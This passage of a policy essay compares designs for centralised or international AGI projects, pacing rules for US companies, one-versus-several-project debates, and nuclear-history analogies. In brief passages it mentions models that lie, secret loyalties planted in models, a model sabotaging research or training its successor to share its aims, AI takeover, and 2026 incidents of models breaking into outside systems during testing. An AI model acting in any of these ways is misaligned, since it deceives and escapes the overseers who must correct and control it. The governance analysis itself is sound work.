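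The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints: before a model's initial training, after it, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or compute. Each time, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. Work would continue only if a supermajority agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse models the selection of members on the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them. The AGI board would need binding power over a project that the president might consider vital to national security, which is a lot to ask Congress to grant.

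Forethought's design relies more on votes between countries. Major decisions, such as choosing the company and deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States and all the other founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough to meet the first requirement. Starting a training run is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could apparently begin one with its own 52%, provided it followed a safety policy that a supermajority had approved.

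Physical safeguards would protect the other founders. Half of the project's compute would be outside the United States, each founder would hold parts of the encrypted models, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches. A milder version would let each founder destroy only the chips it owned.

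Bostrom suggests a similar device, but to stop the US government from seizing a company in which foreigners had invested. A group of countries would hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval. For safety, Bostrom relies on the host government, which could block a product or suspend development, and which might place its own representatives inside the company because ordinary regulation would be too slow. Protecting the company from seizure could conflict with safety. Bostrom hopes influential shareholders would defend the company against confiscation, but they would also lose money in a long safety pause and might resist that too.

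Brundage wants to separate where people build AI from who decides what they build. Governments and the public would help set the acceptable level of risk. People chosen by lot might make some decisions, because a country with its own secret project could otherwise vote for delay while it caught up. Companies would test one another's models, outside scientists would study them through secure access, and the US National Security Agency might regularly try to break in. Belfield expects a joint project to be easier to monitor than a national one, because partners would have to know when a large training run was due to begin, and the project could share some of that information with adversaries to reassure them.

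### Developers left outside

Belfield proposes a partnership of governments and companies that would absorb private developers by controlling chips, without banning their work. The plan has five phases. First, the members agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance. Second, they train a frontier model. Third, if the pilot succeeds, they buy later generations of chips and expand. Fourth, manufacturers sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, or perhaps exclusively, until it moves on to newer ones. Private developers can join or work on smaller models with older chips. Fifth, the partnership negotiates monitoring arrangements with adversaries such as China, which Belfield would exclude from membership because of the risk of espionage.

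Chip allocation would limit small developers without anyone having to find them, since no start-up or academic group could afford a frontier cluster. But it depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. Belfield says the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed that need. Chip allocation would not limit someone who invented a sufficiently efficient method.

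Forethought's draft treaty has the same weakness. Member countries would allow training runs above 10²⁷ computing operations only with the project's approval and with checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much AI research. The project could change the threshold as methods improved, but it would first have to learn of the improvements. Non-members that kept to the limit and did not attack members would receive some of the profits, access to some models and promises to respect their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade with members.

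Brundage addresses the risk of a breakthrough by outsiders most directly. At first there might be no law against competing with the collaboration, so members would watch outsiders through surveillance and espionage. The collaboration would learn from research everywhere and publish only some of its own. It might divide its technical secrets among separate teams so that no defector could take them all, but this could make outsiders trust it less. Brundage thinks outsiders could overtake the collaboration only with a method it did not already know, and only if that method's advantage outweighed the collaboration's lead in compute and other methods.

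Brundage acknowledges that outsiders could be dangerous even while they trail the collaboration, because some capabilities, such as designing new biological weapons, may become dangerous at a fixed level, no matter how far ahead the leader is. The collaboration would then have to use its lead to defend everyone else.

Foreign governments are a problem for every design. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that if the US project paused, it would tell China, show evidence of the danger and seek a treaty. Bostrom hopes that rivals who owned shares would feel less need to race, but doesn't expect share ownership to make them give up their own projects at present. He adds that founding an international project does not close anyone else's. The Soviet Union and its partners built Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat, and a monopoly on AGI would need a separate agreement to stop competing work. Brundage accepts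 that a "CERN for AI" resembles the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 for controlling atomic energy, but thinks AI's concentrated supply chain and its origins in private companies might lead to a different result.

### Pressure to approve the next experiment

These institutions could still develop AI quickly. Forethought's project would fund significantly larger training runs, and the main purpose of its monopoly is to let the developers pause for a few months at critical moments. Brundage divides the work into four steps: secure the chips and data centres, advance safety research and agree on a plan, scale AI well beyond human intelligence, and distribute the benefits. Brundage expects capabilities to advance faster in the third step than they otherwise would, because members would pool compute, staff and secrets.

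Security would cause some delay. According to Belfield, protecting models from foreign intelligence services could mean intrusive vetting, travel limits, and work in cramped, windowless rooms, all of which would probably slow research and deter recruits. Requiring evidence of safety would cause a larger delay. Hastings-Woodhouse believes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, and concludes that a project that followed the rules would have to delay AGI until somebody could.

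Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, doubt that any institution would wait until it could be built safely. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes two arguments. First, if nobody knows how to build safe superintelligence, a united group of researchers doesn't know either, just as a union of alchemists could not have turned lead into gold. Second, the leaders of an international centre might have to refuse thousands of proposals over several decades, while talented researchers promised them a cure for cancer and untold wealth. The page argues that leaders who thought their job was to approve research would eventually approve something fatal.

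The writers compare this with Chernobyl, where operators had made three earlier attempts at the safety test that led to the disaster, and with the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched after three delays. They chose these examples because both ended badly, so the examples don't show how often organisations cancel something a fourth time. The writers also say they are less sure about institutions than about machine intelligence. But making many decisions is a serious problem even for a careful institution. If a board considers a thousand dangerous proposals and has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly approving each, it has a 63% chance of approving at least one.

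None of the designers replies to the institute by name, but two have partial answers. Brundage expects that a collaboration with few close rivals could slow down more easily, and would keep its staff and data centres busy with useful applications during a pause. That might relieve some of the pressure, though Brundage accepts that outsiders' progress would limit how long the pause could last. Hastings-Woodhouse would make refusal the default. Developers would have to convince a supermajority of the board to approve an experiment, and the board would not have to prove it dangerous. This should reduce bad approvals, but the same board would still face the same researchers year after year.

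In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects similar pressure on any treaty that limits AI. Companies would work hard to meet whatever condition allowed the limits to rise, whether or not the danger had passed. Finke recommends a fixed period before any relaxation, during which a new organisation would decide what evidence to require afterwards. Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. A fixed period would spare leaders from deciding on one proposal after another, but developers who expected the limits to end could spend it preparing to speed up.

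### Slowing companies without merging them

A government could instead leave the companies separate and limit how fast each one advances. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to pace automated AI development. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out four options for US companies in *How to pace the US frontier*, which they describe as tentative. They work with the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used to calibrate a race model.

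The simplest design is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for customers. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap while officials prepare an arrangement that allows training to resume.

The second option would set minimum shares of compute, perhaps 70% for running models for outside customers and 25% for safety work that companies publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the shares. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so a company that used it to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its rivals. Auditors would therefore not have to decide what counts as safety research.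 The 70% minimum would also leave companies little compute to speed up their research, which is how laboratories offset extra safety in Gan's model. A company could still double its research by doubling its total compute, so the government would need to measure capabilities and adjust the percentages.

The third option would let companies use a model for AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. This would weaken the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own aims. Auditors would have to decide which uses counted as AI research, and this could be difficult when the same model writes code for every part of a company.

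Finally, the government could set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors judge whether companies were below it. Lifland and colleagues think this would be best if officials did it well, because companies could advance whenever they had strong evidence of safety and would have a reason to choose safer methods, even very inefficient ones. Their example ceiling, a 1% existential risk per month, is less strict than it sounds, because one company at the ceiling for a year would create a risk of about 11%, and three companies with independent risks would create about 30%. The assessments would also be subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

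Lifland and colleagues would introduce the options roughly in that order, choosing either the compute shares or the nine-month rule. Neither of these two requires anyone to approve each experiment, so both avoid part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's objection. Companies would probably lobby over the percentages or the number of months instead, but officials would face that lobbying less often than a board reviewing every new model would. The risk ceiling would again require repeated judgements.

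These rules would not bind foreign developers, but Lifland and colleagues expect them to slow China anyway, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Lifland and colleagues would still move to international limits as early as possible. Their approach would keep several companies in business and avoid some of the concentration of power that a merger would create, but it would need inspectors with deep access to every company.

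| Design | Owner | Who can stop work | Monitoring | Outsiders | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government project (Hastings-Woodhouse) | US government controls it | Staff briefly; board; president | Auditors and risk team | Little compute at home; diplomacy abroad | Safety cases |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | US, allies and companies | Mainly the US government | Partners and independent testers | Last access to new chips | Testing and security |
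| International project (Forethought) | Member states and investors | Member votes; kill switches | Treaty oversight | Training limit; trade rewards and penalties | Monopoly allows pauses |
| "CERN for AI" (Brundage) | Companies and countries; form undecided | Undecided; wide public input | Rival companies and outside scientists | Surveillance; a large lead | Security and safety come first |
| Open global investment (Bostrom) | Shareholders worldwide | Host government; company board | Regulators, perhaps inside the company | Optional licensing; invitation to invest | Regulation; fewer rivals in the one-company version |
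| Pacing without merger (Lifland and colleagues) | Existing companies | US government | Auditors inside companies | Less to copy or steal | Limits on compute, model use or risk |

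## Assessments of one project against several

The designers disagree about whether developers should merge. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares one project with several on racing, information security and the concentration of power. They define centralising as merging all the Western AGI projects or closing all but the leader, either of which would need heavy involvement from the US government. They treat "Western" as nearly the same as "American", because Google DeepMind has most of its data centres in the United States and they expect AGI too soon for developers outside the United States and China to matter.

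On their definition, AI development is centralised only if one project does all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Strict regulation of several companies is therefore an alternative to centralisation, and much of their argument depends on how well such regulation would work. A critic replied that regulators who decided which models each company could train, and how, would in effect have centralised development.

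### Competition at home

A single Western project would have no Western competitor to beat. Hadshar and Davidson think this would reduce racing less than one might expect, since teams within the project could still compete and a government could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition can also improve safety. Companies have reason to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

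Customers' behavior has so far given little support to the case for consumer pressure. In a 2025 comment on the LessWrong copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a reader observed that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including the reader, had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. One author agreed that this weakened the case, but doubted that a typical government-led project would do much better.

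The authors also argue that one responsible company could help everyone. It might discover how to make powerful AI reliably safe and share the method, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power, or show that careful development can be profitable. The critic estimated that the first achievement, if it happened, would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, the second 30% and the third 20%, but doubted that a company would give competitors such valuable secrets.

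One author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the safety problem, than a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The single project would have a 60% chance of failing, but the five would certainly include three unsafe ones, so the preference makes sense only if the two safe projects could protect people from the other three. The author thought they probably could for the next few years, but that this might change once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. The strength of the urn argument depends on the same disagreement about attack and defence.

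Hadshar and Davidson considered it feasible for regulation to control the worst effects of racing between Western companies, but it has also made less progress than they hoped. In July 2026, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) still described intense pressure on every company not to slow down alone. Two months later, executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) says the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority that could receive reports or impose sanctions. A determined government could do much more, but the comparison between a single project and well-regulated companies is still largely hypothetical.

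### The race with China

Merging Western AI companies would pool the compute they now use to train separate models of similar ability. One project could use the same chips for a single larger training run or a wider range of experiments. This would probably bring AGI sooner, which seems contrary to the aim of slowing development. Hadshar and Davidson point out that pooling compute could also give the United States a longer lead over China, and therefore more time to pause when AI first became dangerous.

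Suppose American companies would reach that point in 24 months and Chinese companies in 33, giving the Americans a nine-month lead. If pooling compute saved the Americans six months, their lead would grow to 15 months. If China then centralised its own developers and saved eight months, the lead would shrink to seven, and safety researchers in both countries would have less time than if neither had centralised. These figures are invented, and Hadshar and Davidson do not estimate how much time either country would save. One of them said in the comments that they had not thought deeply about how much more compute a central project would have.

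China might also try to obstruct the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A longer lead would reduce the danger only if American leaders were willing to use it to pause. If they had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically harder, even with a long lead.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also expect a secret military project to encourage a militarised race, and think the United States could lose it. Developers need chips, data centres and electricity to scale up AI, and China is good at building infrastructure. It planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and each year it adds five times as much power generation as America does. Chessen and Martell would prefer a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo, which cost about the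 same share of national income as the atomic bomb project, 0.4% a year. They hope that presenting AGI as peaceful science would reduce the risk of conflict. But Apollo was itself a race against the Soviet Union, so a civilian programme could still be rushed.

A joint American and Chinese project would address this rivalry directly. One author thought the case for it was probably stronger than the case for merging American companies, because the US government can regulate competition at home but not competition with China. The authors thought the two governments were very unlikely to agree to a joint project. Even if they did, each might run a secret national project and use spies to pass it what the joint project learned.

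### Fewer targets, stronger attackers

Anyone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) gets the model without paying to train it. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have a larger security budget than any one company and better access to government protection.

A single project's enemies might try harder, though. China could take a national project as proof that the United States considered AGI decisive, and attack before the defences were ready. The project might also employ more people than the companies it replaced. In one hypothetical example, three laboratories with 100 employees each become a project with 1,000, because the government spends heavily to beat China. Each additional employee is another person who could leak secrets or work for a foreign government.

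A reader used invented numbers to argue that several projects would be easier to steal from than one, even if each were harder to steal from individually. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. If there are three companies and the attackers' chance against each is only 33%, they have a 70% chance of stealing from at least one. The chance against each would have to fall to about 21% before the three companies together were as secure as the single project.

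This calculation assumes independence, as does the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse, but three companies relying on the same flawed software could be no easier to rob than one. It also counts every theft as equally serious, although thieves would gain less from a company well behind the leader. Hadshar and Davidson care more about whether security would be good enough than about which arrangement is more secure. One of them expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth of five commonly used security levels, and possibly to the fifth, which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

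Another reader objected that the authors compared the two arrangements at the same date, when a merged project would have a more advanced model and so more to steal. The reader argued that at the same level of capability, the model would be just as tempting and the single project would guard it better. One of the authors replied that the government's commitment to AGI would increase China's motivation whatever the model could do. This would presumably matter less if the government had centralised development for safety, but the author thought a project to beat China was much more likely.

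Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation would do more to protect models from weaker thieves than from China. Terrorist groups and small states might give up if theft became harder, but China has the skill to keep trying, and centralisation could give it more reason to.

### Concentrated power

A single project would have no Western competitors, which would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its malpractice. Without them, a few insiders could more easily give a model secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards the interests of its developers or some other small group. Because a president's attention is limited, the project would probably also work more closely with the US government than several companies could, which would make the officials best placed to restrain the project its partners.

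Competition also encourages companies to sell their best systems. A monopoly could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the most capable ones to strengthen its position. One reader replied that the project would still have a strong incentive to sell its newest models, which would earn a lot of money, but accepted that it might have an even stronger incentive to keep them for its own research and planning. Hadshar and Davidson fear that people without access would lose much of their influence over the future. In the worst case, a small group could use its exclusive access to seize power permanently.

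*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against centralisation, compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which could give its maker control of the rest of the world. It still acknowledges that decentralised development could make high safety standards harder to maintain.

These worries assume that people would control the AI. A reader pointed out that who owns a project matters much less if its AI takes over. Hadshar and Davidson put the probability of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with people's, below 10%, and had not modelled how to weigh that risk against concentrated power. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a good deal of concentration to reduce it. One of the two replied that centralisation might instead make an AI takeover more likely by intensifying the race with China.

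Their best guess is that centralising would probably be net bad because it would concentrate power, but they are much surer that nobody should be confident about this. They say they could be wrong if several companies prove impossible to secure, if governments fail to regulate racing, if China barely speeds up in response, or if somebody designs a single project with robust limits on its power. They also think that having a good version of either arrangement rather than a bad one matters more than the choice between one project and several.

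Months later, one of them had become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than one. The same author also thought two were probably better than six. At least seven American companies now build their own models, so this is an argument for substantial consolidation, as long as at least two projects remain.

### Whether a single project would be slower

John Wentworth, a prominent LessWrong writer, replied that the analysis had missed the most important consideration, that centralisation "would likely massively slow down capabilities progress". Hadshar and Davidson had mentioned bureaucracy and reduced innovation, but only as reasons the United States might not increase its lead. For people who think safety researchers need more time, slower progress is the main attraction of a merger. One author called this a great point and a reasonable position, but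 did not want bureaucracy that slowed everything down indiscriminately and made people less competent at reducing the risks.

Wentworth said that the Manhattan Project was a poor test of whether central control had slowed the American nuclear programme, because hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it began. He considered fusion power a better one. In the 1960s, many groups were trying different designs and learning quickly. One faction then calculated how the performance of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor, improved with size, and argued for building one very large machine instead of many small ones. It won most of the government funding for about half a century. Wentworth believes that progress became very slow and that far better designs probably went undiscovered.

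Another reader thought that fusion researchers had been waiting for better magnets, materials and electronics, in which case centralisation could have been a result of the difficulty and not its cause. A third replied that, by a rough estimate from Wikipedia, about half of this century's fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s. The same reader blamed centralisation for researchers' failure to try ceramic superconductors in tokamaks in the 1990s, when they could have. Both explanations could be partly right. Nobody in the discussion could say how quickly fusion would have advanced with more varied funding, so the example is better evidence that centralisation can slow research than of how much it does.

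Fusion may also be a misleading guide to AI. Supporters of the tokamak bet on scaling up one design and waited decades for the result. AI developers have made a similar bet on larger models and more compute, but they have released stronger systems every few months. A central project that abandoned other approaches to scale up the current method might therefore go faster for several years. Its narrow focus would become a disadvantage only when the method stopped improving or an outsider found a better one.

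Poor management could slow the project sooner. One reader listed some of the thousands of small decisions that affect an AI developer's speed, from hiring and promotion to debugging training runs, and thought that a badly run organisation could achieve less than a well-run one with a tenth of its budget. A single project would probably have worse management than the best of several companies. For example, if each developer's management quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, one developer scores 0.5 on average, while the best of three scores 0.75. However, the best of three companies would have only part of a merged project's compute.

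A government trying to win a race would also try to remove such delays. It could excuse the project from ordinary purchasing rules, pay high salaries and keep the most successful company's managers. It might also avoid a merger for fear of delay. One reader expected the Trump administration to avoid one for this reason, and to put more money into existing companies while monitoring them closely. If governments reason this way, they will tend to merge developers only when they expect that to speed up the work.

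They could be mistaken, and end up with a slow project by accident. That would be less useful than deliberate caution, because bureaucracy delays safety researchers too, and the delays don't necessarily come at the most dangerous moments. It could also use up the country's lead. In the earlier example, if bureaucracy lengthened the Americans' 24 months to 36, China would get there first, after 33. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had less American work to copy, but a US president who saw the lead shrinking would probably order the project to hurry.

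Some of the project's other features could help more reliably. Fewer people would have to agree before work stopped, and researchers who saw early signs that a model was deceiving them could investigate without falling behind a domestic competitor. Wentworth's reply is therefore strong if a government creates the project in order to be careful. It could then outweigh the other considerations for anyone who thinks safety research needs time more than anything else. The reply is weaker if the purpose is to beat China, because the managers would be trying to move fast and the project would be slow only if they failed.

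### Mergers, suppliers and licences

AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* recommends mergers between competitors, but warns against letting one company control the whole supply chain. In its example, separate companies make the chips, maintain the operating systems, collect the data, train the base models and fine-tune them. None of the five has a competitor, so if one becomes alarmed and slows down, the others cannot replace it. If each company had an independent 30% chance of slowing down in time, the chance that at least one did would be 83%, compared with 30% if a single company controlled everything.

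AI Impacts doubts that any one of the five could stop development completely. Each could hold up the others out of greed or needless alarm, so the most pessimistic company would have an outsized influence, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. The plan might also be hard to carry out, because American antitrust authorities usually challenge mergers between competitors more readily than mergers with suppliers. Even talking about a slowdown carries some legal risk. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements.

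Some companies already control much of their own supply chain. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) noted that Google designed its own AI chips, ran its own data centres and wrote its own software. Howard opposed proposals to license frontier models on safety grounds. Under licensing, he argued, most people would use AI through a restricted service, while a few companies kept the full models. If AI became extremely powerful, those companies would have an enormous advantage, and people who wanted a share of that power would try to steal the models, train their own, or take over the companies and the licensing board. Established companies might also influence the board to exclude competitors, and the public would depend on a handful of organisations making no serious mistakes.

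Howard would regulate risky uses of AI instead, require companies to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and make powerful models widely available so that more people could help with defence. This proposal depends partly on Howard's claim that a model cannot do harm until somebody uses it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2026 incidents in which models broke into outside systems during testing, because the developers caused harm before anyone had put the models to their intended use. But the incidents do not weaken Howard's warning about the licensing board, and a merged developer would be even more attractive than the board to anyone who wanted power.

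In June 2026, Adam Thierer set out a broader case against state control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He objects to nationalisation and to milder versions, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company. He argues that in a market many firms can try ideas and find out which ones work, whereas officials would have to choose the winners themselves. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulations.

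Thierer and Wentworth both expect central control to reduce innovation, but Thierer considers this a drawback and Wentworth a possible benefit. Thierer's argument about innovation will therefore not persuade people who want slower progress, unless the lost innovations would have made AI safer. His fears for free speech and political freedom apply at any speed of development. Partial public ownership might not slow development, since a government that owned half of a company would profit from its growth.

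### A few companies writing the rules

Companies that set common rules could gain some of the power of a merger while remaining separate. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development, Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, accused the leading developers of trying to form a cartel. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published by Cohere, Gomez accepts that AI needs safeguards but objects to a few American companies choosing them and deciding how fast the technology should advance.

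Gomez's main example is the credit-rating industry. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three firms official status as rating agencies without publishing criteria by which others could earn it. Twenty-five years later, there were still only three. They took payment from the companies whose securities they graded, and they later gave their highest rating to the risky mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez also cites European car manufacturers, who won an exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that cars were so complex and so important to safety that manufacturers had to keep control over who sold and repaired them.

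People usually object to cartels because they raise prices by producing less, which would not trouble someone who wanted less frontier AI. The rating agencies are a more relevant warning because the government had favoured them for judging risk, and they failed at it. The companies they graded paid them, which probably explains part of that failure, so admitting more agencies might not have prevented it. A public inspectorate with its own budget would avoid that conflict of interest. Gomez also has an interest, since Cohere competes with the companies that would write the rules.

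Other critics who don't run a competing developer share the concern. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has proposed an American-led standards body. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* calls the offer self-serving but worth accepting, provided that governments can enforce the standards.

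### Safeguards against the project itself

Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. Safeguards would probably last longer if the project's leaders benefited from keeping them.

Good security would probably last, because the leaders would want to protect their models from theft. But the secrecy that kept spies out could also hide malpractice from the public. Promises to run the project as peaceful science, or to use any lead to pause, would be less likely to last, because the leaders could abandon them under a new president or after an alarming report about China.

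Legal limits on the project's power would be even weaker. Congress could forbid the project to buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians, and could require it to publish its risk assessments and let other companies adapt and sell its models. But a monopoly that withheld its best systems would not lose customers to rivals, as a company in a competitive market would. It would only be breaking a rule, and the government responsible for enforcing that rule might by then depend on the project for its defence.

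One author suggests restricting a "Pre-Training Project" to pre-training, safety assessment and the further training needed for those tasks. More than five private companies would then fine-tune the models and sell access to them. No Western rival could race the project to a larger pre-training run, and the project could not charge the public monopoly prices or use its profits for politics. But the companies could still compete to make the finished models more capable, and the author accepts that more work is needed on whether anyone could reliably hold the project to its limits. The project would have the most powerful models before anyone else, and could refuse to give the companies the next one.

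Copies of model weights that others already hold would be harder to take back. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that, in a world with several projects, the leader should have to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. If a single project had to share weights with outside experts in a similar way, they could search recent models for secret loyalties. But thieves would have more places to steal the weights from, and the copies would offer less protection as the project's unreleased models pulled further ahead of them.

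## Nuclear and pathogen research under central control

Nobody has built the single AI project that much of the debate is about, but governments have already moved other dangerous research into controlled institutions, most thoroughly in nuclear physics and less so in work on deadly microbes. These cases give some evidence of whether central control slows research, makes it safer and stops outsiders from doing the same work.

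### The Manhattan Project and the American monopoly

Consolidation made research much faster in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. From 1939 to 1941, a government committee gave small grants to physicists at separate universities and achieved little. The Army took charge in 1942. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, and by the end of the war it had cost about $2 billion. Its managers didn't know which method of making bomb material would work, so they paid for several at once. The project tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, less than three years after General Leslie Groves took command.

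As Wentworth observed, there was little Western bomb research for the Manhattan Project to absorb, so it can't show what would happen if a government merged several companies already doing AI research. But it does show how hard such an institution can be to stop. The scientists who urged the government to start the project feared a German bomb. By late 1944, American intelligence officers had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but work continued, and Joseph Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist who resigned over it. A national AI project founded to beat China could similarly continue even after evidence showed that China was far behind.

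The Manhattan Project's safety record was mixed. Before the first test, its physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. A safety case for a new AI model would need roughly this kind of check. But in 1945 and 1946, two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after separate accidents with the same plutonium core.

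The Manhattan Project also failed to keep its secrets from Soviet spies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including one by the philosopher Toby Ord that discusses this espionage. Ord concludes that an AI project guarded as well as Los Alamos would still leak its main ideas, leaving rivals close behind and little time for safety work at the end. This is a problem for designs such as Forethought's, which rely on a monopoly's lead to allow a pause at the critical moment.

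Congress turned the wartime arrangement into a peacetime monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that made it. Information about weapons and their material became secret by default until the commission released it. No private company could own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954.

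The monopoly developed weapons quickly. In 1949, after the first Soviet test, the commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them within months, and the United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. By then the commission had opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos. The American stockpile grew from 9 weapons in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967. An AI board with only advisory powers might be overruled as Oppenheimer's was, which is a reason to take seriously Hastings-Woodhouse's demand that the board's decisions bind the project.

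Central control did not prevent serious accidents either. In 1954 a bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the force its designers expected, and fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Atomic Energy Commission was also responsible for both promoting atomic energy and regulating its safety, and Congress broke it up in 1974 largely for that reason. A national AI project that wrote its own safety rules would have the same conflict of interest.

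### Plans for an international owner

In March 1946 the US State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the first detailed design for a worldwide monopoly on a dangerous technology. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that enriched uranium or made plutonium in dangerous amounts, and do all research on nuclear explosives. Countries could have got licences for safer work, such as running small research reactors.

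The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed international ownership because it judged inspection alone to be unreliable. If countries ran their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each one was secretly serving an unlawful purpose. If only the international authority could run them, finding any other plant would prove a violation. The report also proposed that the authority do leading research, since inspectors who fell behind the science might not recognise a new route to a bomb. Forethought's project would need similar expertise to keep its limit on AI training runs up to date.

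Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons and the destruction of existing ones first, and would not give up its veto. During the talks the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific, and Soviet physicists continued their own programme. In December a UN commission approved the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

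The scholars Hatz reviews emphasize different causes of the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They contrast the plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they think became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both stood to gain from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

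If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, the country that leads in AI is badly placed to propose a monopoly, even if it thinks the terms are generous. Forethought's plan would give the United States a majority of the votes and leave China out of the founding group, so Chinese leaders could reasonably view it much as Soviet leaders viewed Baruch's. But Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement in the years between 1944 and 1951, when senior officials seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive, because the bomb had shocked them. After an AI disaster or a narrow escape, officials might be willing to consider other radical plans.

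### Who else built the bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans. The previous month, the CIA had put the most probable date at mid-1953. The Soviet design closely followed the American plutonium bomb, and historians commonly estimate that spying saved a year or two. A shortage of uranium was also an obstacle, and Soviet physicists fuelled their first reactor partly with uranium found in Germany.

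A monopoly can exclude a former partner, as the American one did Britain. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but the 1946 Act cut their government off from American secrets. Britain then built a bomb alone and tested it in 1952. France followed in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel almost certainly has nuclear weapons but has never confirmed it, while South Africa built six and dismantled them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he warned that there might be 15 to 25 in the 1970s.

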